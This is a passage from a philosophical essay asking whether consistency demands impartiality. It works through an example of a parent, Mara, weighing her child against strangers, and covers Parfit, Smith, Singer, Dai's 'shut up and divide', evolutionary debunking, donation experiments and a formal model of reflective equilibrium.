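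The egoist could also deny that he has to treat persons and times alike. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, points out that Parfit gives no argument for treating pain as rationally important in a way that, say, the smell of eucalyptus is not. Adams sees no reason why people who find egoism plausible should need a special argument for treating one relation as important and another as unimportant. They could also borrow a justification from Sidgwick, who called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental". Every part of my life is equally mine, whereas your life is not mine at all.

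### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from something even an egoist can't deny, which is that he acts for purposes. The argument of his *Reason and Morality* (1978) runs as follows:

1. When I act, I regard my purpose as good.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, because otherwise I would be accepting that other people may take them away.
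4. My claim rests only on my being an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other agent.

Most of the controversy concerns the third step. Jan Narveson objects that successful action requires enough non-interference from others, but not a *right* to it. A burglar needs the homeowner to stay asleep, but he doesn't have to believe she owes it to him. If he universalises what he does believe, he concludes only that other burglars need their victims to stay asleep too, which gives him no duty to anyone.

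If the third step worked, Gewirth's argument would require protecting everyone's basic freedom and well-being. The dying stranger might then have a claim on Mara's antibiotic, but Mara could still favour her child in everything beyond those basic needs.

### "Everyone should favour their own children"

In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which he could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid who was Godwin's mother. He thought he should save the archbishop, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" that could overturn that judgment.

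The main reply is that a rule can favour one's own without referring to anyone in particular. "Save your own mother" picks out a different woman for each rescuer, whereas "Save Godwin's mother" picks out the same woman for all of them. Being the rescuer's mother is a general feature of a case, like being the nearest person to the door. So the rule that everyone should favour their own children is fully universal, and a parent who follows it treats like cases alike.

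Common-sense morality contains many principles of this form. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, describes permissions to do less good than we could in order to benefit people close to us, such as giving two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger. These permissions are agent-relative, and most people also believe in agent-relative duties, such as a duty to help a sister before a stranger whose need is somewhat more urgent.

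Universalisability still constrains partial people. Mara can't keep the antibiotic for her child and condemn the stranger's father for keeping his medicine for his own child. If being a parent justifies her in giving her child three times the weight, it justifies him in doing the same. She can keep the weight of three, or raise it to thirty, as long as she accepts the same weight for other parents in the same position.

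Fixed-group partiality is more vulnerable. Suppose a Kenyan believes that everyone should favour the French, and his only reason is that they are French. We can describe another nation with the same language, institutions and history but a different name. He would have to withhold his favour from that nation even though it has the same general features. His judgment then depends only on a name, so universalisability rules it out.

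Someone who thinks the French deserve more can defend that judgment by finding a general feature that justifies it. He might say that people who maintain a great culinary tradition deserve more, but then he must also favour the Japanese if they meet the description. He could keep adding details until only France fits. The principle would then contain no names, and universalisability alone couldn't exclude it. Excluding it would take something like Hare's further test of whether he could still want everyone to follow the principle if he imagined himself as one of the people it disfavours.

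Some people who favour a group can state their view without naming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elitist who believes the powerful have many rights that ordinary people lack, and who expects anyone judging correctly to agree. His view is as universal as "everyone should favour their own children", but it is far from impartial.

Hare would not be satisfied with the rule about children either. He would ask whether Mara could still prescribe it if she imagined herself as an orphan with nobody to favour her. But that question counts against the rule only if she must treat the orphan's position as possibly hers and give the orphan's wishes as much weight as her own, and Hare's critics reject those steps.

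### When every parent favours their own child

Parfit's other argument is against agent-relative partiality. He describes cases in which children end up worse off when all their parents favour their own. Suppose Mara and another parent, Tom, can't communicate, and each can give either 2 units of benefit to their own child or 3 units to the other's child. The table shows the total each child receives.

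| | Tom helps his own child | Tom helps Mara's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara helps her own child** | Mara's child 2, Tom's child 2 | Mara's child 5, Tom's child 0 |
| **Mara helps Tom's child** | Mara's child 0, Tom's child 5 | Mara's child 3, Tom's child 3 |

Mara's child gets 2 more units if Mara helps her own child, whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom and his child. But if both parents favour their own children, each child gets 2 units, and if neither does, each child gets 3. The parents are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both may be entirely unselfish.

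Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. The result is worse for both Mara's child and Tom's, so each parent has reason to regret it from a partial point of view, and Parfit doesn't need to judge them by an impartial total.

He thinks two-parent cases are rare but many-parent cases are common. In one, poor fishermen feed their children from a shrinking stock of fish. Suppose there are 20 families, and each father who limits his catch loses 10 units of food for his own children but adds 2 units for every family, including his own. If all 20 hold back, each family gains 40 units and loses 10. If only five do, their children gain 10 and lose 10, so at least six must hold back for their children to be better off than if nobody did. Even then, each of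 the six could feed his own children better by fishing freely, because holding back loses them 10 units and gains them only 2.

Parfit proposes revising common-sense morality for such cases. Ideally, nobody would give priority to their own, and each person ought to stop doing so if they believe enough others will too. But he doesn't want people to stop loving their children. In his most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Six children live if both save the other's, compared with two if both save their own. Parfit accepts that loving parents might find it impossible to let one of their own children die, and he thinks it would be better on the whole if they kept that love. He is stricter about governments, which he thinks should be able to stop putting their own citizens first when stopping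 would be better for all their citizens.

The disputed premise is that a moral theory fails if it is collectively self-defeating. The self-interest theory is also collectively self-defeating, but Parfit doesn't count this against it, because it is a theory about what is rational for an individual. Adams compares an egoist's adviser to a sports coach, who doesn't promise that her advice will work as well if the other team follows it too. Parfit thinks morality is different because it is essentially a collective code.

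Adams rejects the argument even for morality. He denies that our only aim toward the people close to us is to advance their interests. A lawyer, for example, also has to keep faith with her client and respect his decisions, so getting him a better outcome doesn't always achieve her moral aims better. Adams also cites Arthur Kuflik's argument that common-sense morality needs no revision to handle the fishermen. It already requires them to try to agree on a limit, and on this view a father acts wrongly if he fishes freely while enough others hold back. Parfit later granted this point.

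The argument also applies only when each side can help the other. If Mara could do more for Tom's child than for her own, but Tom could do nothing for hers, favouring her own child would not be self-defeating, as Parfit says of such cases. The dying stranger is in the same position as Tom's child, since his family has nothing to send Mara in return. So collective self-defeat gives people no reason to help those who can't benefit their children.

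Parfit's dilemma also does not apply to fixed-group partiality, because it arises only when a theory gives different people different aims. If everyone wants the French to do well, they all have the same aim, and nobody achieves it less well because others pursue it too. The dilemma does challenge the agent-relative partiality that universalisability allows.

### Would coherent people want the same things?

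Even if coherence doesn't directly require impartiality, it might still make everyone's desires converge. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposed that something is desirable only if everyone would want it once they knew the relevant facts and their desires formed the most coherent and unified set possible. "Everyone" here means every possible agent, since agreement among the people who exist could be a coincidence. Smith was optimistic that desires would converge, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has settled disputes that once looked hopeless.

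Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, doubts that this history supports Smith's claim. Much of the moral argument that has produced agreement relied on religious authority or factual errors, or was addressed to people badly placed to object. It also took place largely among people who already shared a moral education and vocabulary. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

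Sobel also points out that Smith's kind of convergence doesn't have to be impartial. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, we want different outcomes, but our desires have the same first-person content, "that I get the larger slice". Smith meant this second kind of agreement. By that standard, people who cared only about their own pleasure would have converged completely, and so would parents who cared only about their own children, even if they were fighting over the last antibiotic.

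Smith has since concluded that his defence of convergence failed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises and makes his own beliefs and desires as coherent as he can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, while Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who looks for principles that people could justify to one another. We could not say that one of them began from bad premises without already knowing what is really desirable, which convergence was supposed to determine.

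Smith's new argument starts from the idea that an ideal agent reliably does what she has reason to do. Other people can interfere with her, and so can her own later self. Smith argues that agents would be most reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities that agency requires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. He therefore counts these two desires as part of being an ideal agent. Both desires are about everybody, so this is a limited form of convergence on impartial concern.

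Smith says explicitly that general, coherent and unified desires don't guarantee this concern. He derives it from the further requirement that ideal agents be as reliable as possible, which someone who thinks coherence is enough to make an agent ideal can reject. His ideal agents are also free to do what they want once they have given enough weight to helping and not interfering, and he leaves those weights vague. A parent could give enough weight to both and still devote most of her time and money to her own child.

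Allan Gibbard poses a more extreme challenge with his ideally coherent Caligula, who wants to torture people for fun, knows all the relevant facts and has no conflicting desires. Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own practical point of view, an idea that Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to make precise in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*. Street accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture, but many of her critics think any theory with this result must be false.

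Their dispute is about whether Caligula has a reason to torture, and both sides can agree that he is coherent. Gewirth would deny that he is coherent, because he thinks Caligula must claim rights for himself that he denies to his victims. But Gewirth's argument depends on the doubtful step from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them. Without that step, Caligula could have coherent desires that have not converged with ours.

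Street stresses how different an ideally coherent Caligula would be from any human being we know. The historical Caligula presumably had attachments and fears that conflicted with his cruelty, so making his desires coherent could have changed him a good deal. Real parents also have conflicting concerns, including some concern for strangers, and we can't infer from the ideally coherent Caligula which of these they would give up if their values were made coherent.

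## When judgments about near and distant people conflict, which gives way?

Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown just to keep their clothes dry, but fine to buy clothes they don't need when the money could help save a child in a poor country. Peter Singer argued in 1971 that these judgments are inconsistent. His essay, reproduced in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, helped inspire that organisation's pledge to give away a tenth of one's income.

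Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad. He adds the principle that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A weaker version, which he thinks is enough for his argument, applies only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter next to a death. By the same principle, someone who could buy new clothes just to look well dressed ought to send the money to refugees instead.

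Singer's principle applies however far away the victim is. He says he doesn't need to defend this at length, because we can't discriminate by distance if we accept "any principle of impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever". But universalisability permits "Rescue people who are near you", which is as universal as "favour your own children". Impartiality does rule it out, but Singer is then assuming impartiality instead of deriving it from consistency. He grants that we may be better able to help people nearby, though he thinks fast transport and communication have removed most of that advantage.

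In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) describes asking his students whether they would have to rescue a drowning child. They all agreed that they would, even if other people were walking past and doing nothing. When he asked whether it would matter if the child were in another country but just as easy to save, nearly all said that distance and nationality made no moral difference. He then pointed out that they could already save lives abroad for the price of a CD. The students asked whether the money would arrive, but few disputed the ethics.

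This is a teacher's account of his own classes, and the students accepted the general claim before they heard what it would require of them. The order of the questions may also have mattered. If Singer had first asked whether it was wrong to buy a CD, most students would probably have said no, and consistency would then have given them a reason to revise their judgment about the pond.

According to Singer's essay, Britain had given £14.75 million to the refugees, or about £1.64 each. Singer took this as evidence that Britain was giving far too little. Someone who instead took £1.64 as the correct value of a stranger's life would have to conclude that saving the child in the pond isn't worth the cost of dry cleaning. That position is consistent, but few people would accept it.

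### Multiplying and dividing

The computer engineer Wei Dai called this alternative "shut up and divide". The phrase reverses "shut up and multiply", a slogan of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both are responses to scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the number of people affected. Yudkowsky's remedy is to multiply our concern for one person by the number of people, even if we can't feel the result.

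Dai noticed the same mismatch while wondering why people were so interested in Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder, perhaps unjustly. Dai had limited concern for humanity, so it seemed crazy to care much about one person who happened to be in the news. Dai reports that caring more about humanity and caring less about such individuals both seem to work as ways to resolve the mismatch. Yudkowsky devoted his life to improving humanity's prospects, and Dai stopped paying attention to cases like Knox's.

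Suppose Mara assigns a value of 10 to a stranger she meets, 100 to a million strangers together, and 1,000 to her own child. If strangers' values must add up, so that a million strangers are worth a million times as much as one, she has to change at least one of the first two numbers. She could keep the 10 and raise the 100 to 10 million, or keep the 100 and lower the 10 to 0.0001.

| | One stranger | A million strangers | Her child | Strangers who equal her child |
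|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 10 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Divide | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

Forced to choose between her child and a million strangers, Mara would save the strangers if she resolved the contradiction by multiplying, and her child if she resolved it by dividing. Any value for a stranger between 0.0001 and 10 would be just as consistent. At 0.1, for example, her child would be worth 10,000 strangers. Removing the contradiction therefore still leaves a 100,000-fold range of possible exchange rates between her child and a stranger.

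Even if Mara multiplies, she isn't impartial, because her child still counts 100 times as much as a stranger. To value them equally, she would have to raise every stranger to 1,000 or lower her child to the value of a stranger. The conflict between 10 and 100 doesn't require either change, because it concerns only strangers.

Multiplying and dividing sometimes lead to the same behaviour. A person who multiplies might ignore Knox because the same effort could help many more people elsewhere, while a person who divides might ignore her because one stranger hardly matters. A system couldn't infer from their lack of interest alone which of them cared about strangers.

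### Value that flattens out

Mara could also keep all three of her numbers by letting the value of strangers rise more and more slowly as their number grows. Suppose she values saving a group of strangers at ten times the sixth root of their number. One stranger is then worth 10, 64 strangers are worth 20, and a million are worth 100, which matches the judgments she started with. If she ranks gambles by the average of this value, her preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. She is even impartial among strangers, because only their number matters. But it would take a trillion strangers to equal her child, and the world's eight billion people are worth only about 450.

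So the choice between multiplying and dividing arises only if the values of strangers must add up. Harsanyi's premises would require this, because they make the moral ranking a weighted sum, but Mara violates one of them, Ex-Ante Pareto. Suppose two strangers are drowning. In the first plan, a coin toss decides whether both live or both die. In the second, the toss decides which one lives. Each stranger has a 50% chance of surviving under either plan, so the plans are equally good according to Ex-Ante Pareto. But saving one stranger is worth 10 to Mara and saving two is worth about 11.2, so she values the first plan at about 5.6 and the second at 10.

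She also has to decide what to count. Suppose a million people are in danger and she can save one. If she counts people saved, the rescue is worth 10. If she counts deaths in the same way, the rescue reduces them from 1,000,000 to 999,999 and is worth about 0.00002. She would contradict herself if she switched between the two depending on how the question was worded.

Actual people seem to do something like counting deaths. Small (2010) describes research in which people valued a single life much less when many people were at risk than when few were. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* objects to this pattern, arguing that knowing about people we can't help shouldn't make us less willing to help those we can.

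Counting people saved avoids this objection but causes trouble when Mara makes several choices. Suppose each rescue takes effort that she weighs at 5. If she starts from zero each time, she will make 64 separate rescues, because she values each at 10. Her effort then totals 320, but her own formula values saving 64 people at only 20. If she keeps a running total instead, the second stranger adds only about 1.2, so she will save one person and let the next drown. And if her total includes everyone anybody has ever saved, the next stranger will add almost nothing, much as if she had divided.

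Dai raised the possibility that we might keep our scope insensitivity, just as we keep our tendency to get bored. Nobody thinks it is a mistake to enjoy a song less on the tenth hearing. But the tenth stranger to drown loses as much as the first. If we care about strangers for their own sakes, that is a good reason to reject Mara's formula. It is a moral reason, though, and Mara could reject it without contradicting herself.

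### Reasons to level up

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks there is a principled reason to care more about strangers instead of less about the people we love. When we get to know someone, we tend to care more about them and to see better why they are worth caring about. The qualities we discover in them, such as humour or courage, seem to have been there before we met. Chappell infers that our indifference to strangers comes from failing to see reasons that already exist. If Mara's child is worth 1,000 because of the child's qualities, strangers with similarly good qualities are worth 1,000 too. This goes much further than multiplying, which would leave each stranger at 10.

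Dai replies that kinship and past favours seem to explain far more of the differences in our concern than familiarity does. Fathers care more about their own children than about strangers' children even before they have seen either. Some married couples care less about each other as the years pass. Dai also mentions the "Cinderella effect", the tendency of stepparents to treat children worse than genetic parents do.

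To test this, Dai imagined an acquaintance drowning in one pond and a stranger drowning in another that is slightly closer, and asked how many of the people we know we would save before the stranger. Dai expected familiarity to make little difference, but Chappell answered perhaps 90 to 99%. Dai concluded that the two of them differed psychologically, so their own reactions didn't settle the question.

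Chappell claims only that we recognise reasons to care about our loved ones that anyone could share, not that all our feelings respond to good qualities. He compares this to Nagel's claim that everyone has a reason to relieve my pain. But Mara can accept that her child's good qualities give everyone a reason to help and still think that being the child's mother gives her another. Chappell's observation leads to equal concern only if we deny that relationships provide reasons of their own, and a partial person can be coherent without denying that.

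We can give distant people's needs as much weight as near people's without feeling as strongly about them. *Overriding virtue* (Chappell, 2019) defends "abstract benevolence", a disposition to let the greater good override our inclination to help people whose needs are smaller but more vivid. Many people find this disposition callous, but Chappell considers it an important virtue for imperfect people living today.

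The ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi proposed an older form of levelling up. In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts the Golden Rule with Mengzi's advice to "extend" our concern for people nearby to those further away. Concern for strangers can then start naturally from feelings we already have. But if Mara extended her concern by raising a stranger from 10 to 50, her child would still count 20 times as much.

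### What we want to want

People who reflect on their own values may find that they wish they cared more about strangers. One respondent to Dai said that he often doesn't want to help strangers but *wants* to want to, and he found no matching desire to stop caring about them. If most people were like him, these second-order desires (desires about one's own desires) would favour multiplying.

Dai proposed a thought experiment to test which judgment gives way. 100 random people are offered a machine that could make them care much more about humanity in total than about themselves, their friends and their families, make them care much less about strangers they happen to meet, or leave them as they are. Dai doubted that most would choose to care more about humanity. A critic predicted that most would refuse any change, because altering one's brain is frightening, but that almost nobody would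 choose to care less about strangers. The critic thought many would accept a milder change that only increased their concern for strangers. These are guesses, since nobody has run the experiment.

The critic also argued that most people imagine the inhabitants of an ideal world as caring a great deal about strangers. Dai replied that wanting everybody to become more altruistic is different from wanting to do so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, I may want us both to cooperate but not want to cooperate if you don't. So the fact that people admire a generous society doesn't show that they want to become more generous regardless of what others do.

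Second-order desires can also support partiality. A tired parent may want to feel more devoted to her child, and few parents want to love their children only as much as they love strangers. If Mara wanted to care more about strangers without caring less about her child, she would have good reason to multiply in the example, but she would keep her exchange rate of 100 to one.

### Evolutionary debunking

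We might instead ask which of the conflicting judgments comes from a trustworthy source. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolution explains away the apparent reasons for favouring ourselves and our families. Parents who put their own children first leave more descendants, so we would expect to find such favouritism compelling whether or not it was justified. Equal concern for all strangers would have made our ancestors less likely to survive and reproduce. They concluded that evolution probably did not produce the belief in universal benevolence directly, and that we more likely reached it by reasoning.

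If this is right, Mara should distrust the 1,000 she assigns to her child. But *Debunking Moral Beliefs* points out that a debunking argument like this one shows that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. The appropriate response is to withhold judgment. Mara would lose her grounds for thinking that her child counts for more than a stranger, and she would still need a positive argument that they count equally.

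The argument may also undermine the concern for strangers that Singer's pond relies on. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where helping a neighbour in trouble could earn help in return and a good reputation. Evolution can therefore explain why we feel so strongly about a child drowning in front of us. If that explanation discredits the 1,000, it should also discredit the 10, leaving Mara no figure to multiply.

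De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that universal benevolence rests on reason, not on these feelings. The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that evolution also explains why we think suffering is bad, since animals that minded injury were more likely to survive. If evolutionary origins discredit partiality, they cast doubt on this belief too, and universal benevolence gives little guidance without some view of what is good or bad for people. If we can defend the belief that suffering is bad despite its origins, people can try to defend partiality in the same way.

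Some people who favour multiplying use evolution differently. They say that our concern for others evolved in groups of at most a few hundred people, so we should trust it at that scale and extend it to larger groups. Dai replies that our ancestors also dealt with neighbouring tribes, which they often raided. Our indifference to outsiders evolved in the same conditions as our kindness to insiders, so we need another reason to extend the kindness instead of the indifference. Simplicity isn't such a reason, because "every stranger counts for 0.0001" is as short a rule as "every stranger counts for 10".

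### Does distance itself matter to people?

People's judgments about near and distant strangers may not conflict. *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (Nagel and Waldmann, 2013) reports five experiments in which physical distance alone did not affect people's sense of obligation.

This fits what Singer's students told him, but it provides little evidence about favouritism toward family or compatriots, because Nagel and Waldmann deliberately kept shared group membership from varying with distance.

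Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, examined where the means of helping were, rather than where the helper was. They found that people could feel more obligated to help when those means were close to the victim. They tested this both by showing people cases separately and by letting them compare cases side by side. The comparison matters because people can't correct an inconsistency between two answers unless they have both in mind.

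### Telling donors about their inconsistency

The closest experimental test of which judgment gives way comes from research on charity. People give more to one specific person than to a large number of people whom they know only as statistics, a pattern called the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested whether donors who learned of this inconsistency would give more to the statistical victims or less to the individual.

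In their first study, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey. Each then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others gave figures about millions of hungry people in Africa. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Average donations were:

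| | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson reduced the gap from $1.66 to 10 cents, almost entirely because people gave less to Rokia. Donations to the people described by statistics barely rose. In Dai's terms, the donors divided, becoming more consistent but less generous.

Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were expected to give Rokia less. To test this, Small and colleagues ran a second study with 99 people. They told half the participants that people react *more* to individuals and the other half that people react *less* to statistics. The wording made no significant difference to donations.

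A third study, with 159 people, left out the lesson and put the statistics in the same letter as Rokia's picture. People gave an average of $2.38 when they saw only Rokia, $1.14 when they saw only the statistics, and $1.43 when they saw both. Small and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Kogut and Ritov asked some people to give to a single victim, asked others to give to a group of victims, and let the rest give to either or both. People who saw only one request gave more to the single victim than to the group. Those who had both options gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them donated and they gave less on average.

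Besides exposing an inconsistency, the comparison with statistics could have made participants feel that a few dollars would make little difference. A fourth study, with 165 people, avoided this problem by using neither a lesson nor a comparison. Before reading the letter, some participants solved arithmetic problems and others described their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave significantly less to Rokia, but the tasks had no effect on gifts to the statistical victims. This supports the researchers' view that deliberate thought weakens strong sympathy but doesn't create sympathy where there is little. The lesson in the first study may therefore have reduced giving because it made people more analytical, not because they wanted to be consistent.

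The original effect has since failed to replicate. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues (2024) found no support for the identifiable victim effect, with an estimated effect size of zero. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* reports that Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov, using 2,003 Americans, and found no difference between what people would contribute to one identified victim and to one unidentified victim. If people don't favour identified victims in the first place, there is no difference in giving for a lesson to remove. The small Pennsylvania studies are therefore weak evidence that consistency usually makes people less generous, although they show how it could.

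Small and colleagues expected the direction of the change to vary. People often feel little for victims from another country or social class, and thinking about such victims might reveal that they deserve help. In a study they cite by Skitka and colleagues, participants decided whether people with AIDS should receive subsidised treatment. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients whom they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals gave blamed patients as much help as the others, while conservatives still gave them less. This suggests that people's existing principles affect which judgment they revise when they think more.

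### When a principle meets a counterexample

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied a conflict between a general principle and a judgment about one case. Most people strongly endorse the principle that when lives are at stake we should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". But in the Transplant dilemma, a surgeon could save five dying patients by taking one other person's organs, and an overwhelming majority think this would be wrong.

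In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story unrelated to morality for a control group. Everyone then rated the principle from 0 to 100, along with other statements that disguised the purpose of the study. About six hours later, 67 of them returned and rated it again. Among those who returned, people who had read Transplant initially rated the principle about 0.8 standard deviations lower than the control group did, and about 0.6 lower after the delay.

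A second experiment started with 373 people and kept 117 for the final analysis. Some of them first rated the principle after a six-hour delay, so nobody had prompted them to reconsider it while the dilemma was fresh. Among these people, a randomly chosen control participant had a 67% chance of agreeing with the principle more than a randomly chosen member of the Transplant group. Among people who rated it immediately, the chance was about 82%.

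Here participants faced pressure to be consistent but no instruction to be impartial, and the more general belief gave way. But Horne and colleagues compared groups and didn't measure each person's agreement before the dilemma. They also acknowledge that some participants may not have realised that "whatever means necessary" included killing an innocent person. Those participants may have learned what the principle meant without changing their values.

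The result is also no evidence of a move toward partiality. Everyone in the Transplant case is a stranger, and a person can refuse to kill one to save five while caring equally about all six. The experiment suggests that when two beliefs conflict, people give up the one they hold less firmly. Someone might still believe that "distance makes no difference" after imagining the pond, but abandon "every life counts equally" after imagining a choice between their own child and two strangers.

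### Choosing from behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls took a different route to impartial choices, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose without knowing who they will be. Suppose we can save either one person or five others. If I have an equal chance of being any of the six, I have a five-in-six chance of surviving if we save the five and a one-in-six chance if we save the one. I will therefore choose to save the five even if I care only about myself.

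Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked participants to consider a dilemma as if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be, and then to answer the ordinary version. These participants chose the option with the greatest total benefit more often than people who hadn't used the veil. This happened in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. Taking another person's perspective or reasoning about probabilities alone didn't explain the effect, which depended on the impartial thinking that the veil encouraged.

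Consistency may have played some part, since people who had just chosen the greater good behind the veil might have wanted to stand by that choice. But that first choice was impartial only because the exercise gave everyone an equal chance of being anyone. Unequal chances could have made it partial, as they do for Harsanyi's observer.

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues later tested the veil on people with a personal stake. Participants considered which policy for allocating scarce ventilators they would want if they didn't know whether they were young or old. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, this shifted preferences toward saving younger patients. Older participants went from opposing priority for the young to supporting it.

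The veil removed participants' bias toward themselves by hiding their age. The study didn't ask them to reconcile conflicting judgments, and it didn't test loyalty to family. Testing that loyalty would have required asking someone like Mara to choose without knowing whether she was the parent, the child or the dying stranger.

Iason Gabriel has proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI systems. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that people who don't know their own position can't tailor principles to their own advantage. They would therefore have to be impartial about themselves, even if their other values were incoherent. But they could still choose a principle that lets parents put their own children first, since any of them might turn out to be a parent or a child.

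## Does fitting principles to moral judgments favour impartial principles?

People usually settle a conflict between two moral judgments by looking for a principle that explains most of what they believe, then deciding what to do about the judgments that don't fit it. This method, called reflective equilibrium, requires more than consistency, because some beliefs must also support or explain others. So if the principles that best explain people's judgments tend to be impartial, the method could reduce favouritism even though consistency alone doesn't require that.

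The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way to justify rules of logic. In his account, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. For example, a gambler may think that a coin is due for tails after five heads in a row. Once he sees that this conflicts with rules of probability he relies on elsewhere, he can give up the inference and keep the rules.

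John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, he started from "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Mara stands to gain from keeping the antibiotic for her child, so her judgment about her own case might not qualify. But her judgment that a father on another continent may put his own child first does qualify, because she gains nothing from it, and it supports agent-relative partiality.

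Rawls also proposed discarding judgments that people make with little confidence. If Mara is certain what she owes her child but unsure what she owes strangers, this would remove her concern for strangers before she had considered any principles. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is also somewhat drawn to equality, but not confidently. Discarding the hesitant judgments would leave only the far-right ones.

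### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her starting judgments, which she changes only slightly. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that one person might reach a utilitarian view this way, and others a Kantian or libertarian one.

Even so, working through cases can change people's minds. In the earlier edition's example, many people first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently can still treat everyone alike over a whole life, which isn't true of a rule based on race. People who accept this argument become more willing to allow unequal treatment at any one time, while still counting everyone equally.

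Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any of these can lead a person to revise even a firmly held judgment. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added that a background theory needs support besides the judgments it is meant to justify. Suppose Mara favours her child and defends this with the theory that parents know best what their children need. She can check that theory by looking at how children fare, so it could give her view extra support. If her theory is only that family ties matter more than other ties, it restates her judgment in general terms and gives it no extra support.

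A wide equilibrium can also include the veil of ignorance as a device for choosing principles. But Mara will use it only if she finds it fair on reflection, and she must already accept a good deal of impartiality to find it fair.

### A formal model

These descriptions don't specify how much fit a person should give up for a simpler theory. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model that forces an answer. It starts with a fixed list of sentences, their negations and the logical relations among them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and the theory's content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores:

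- **Account** measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 penalty point, and each sentence that the theory implies but the person hasn't accepted costs 0.3. The score is 1 − (penalty ÷ number of sentences)², not counting negations as separate sentences.
- **Systematicity** measures how much follows from how few principles. The score is 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ size of the content)².
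- **Faithfulness** measures how far the person has kept her starting commitments. Each one she has dropped or now denies costs 1 point, new commitments cost nothing, and the formula is otherwise the same as for account.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The program chooses the theory that gives the highest overall score with the current commitments, then chooses the commitments that give the highest score with that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that it always stops, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. But it can stop before reaching the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments.

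One of their examples has seven sentences: two rival principles and five judgments, which we can call A to E. The person starts by accepting all five judgments. One principle implies A, B and C but contradicts D. The other implies C, D and E but contradicts B. The sentences have no subject matter, but suppose the principle behind A, B and C is "parents should put their own children first", and its rival is "everyone counts equally". Account has a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. The process then runs as follows:

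1. The program chooses a theory with two principles, "everyone counts equally" and judgment A, which serves as an exception. This theory fits every judgment except B.
2. The person gives up B and accepts everything the theory implies.
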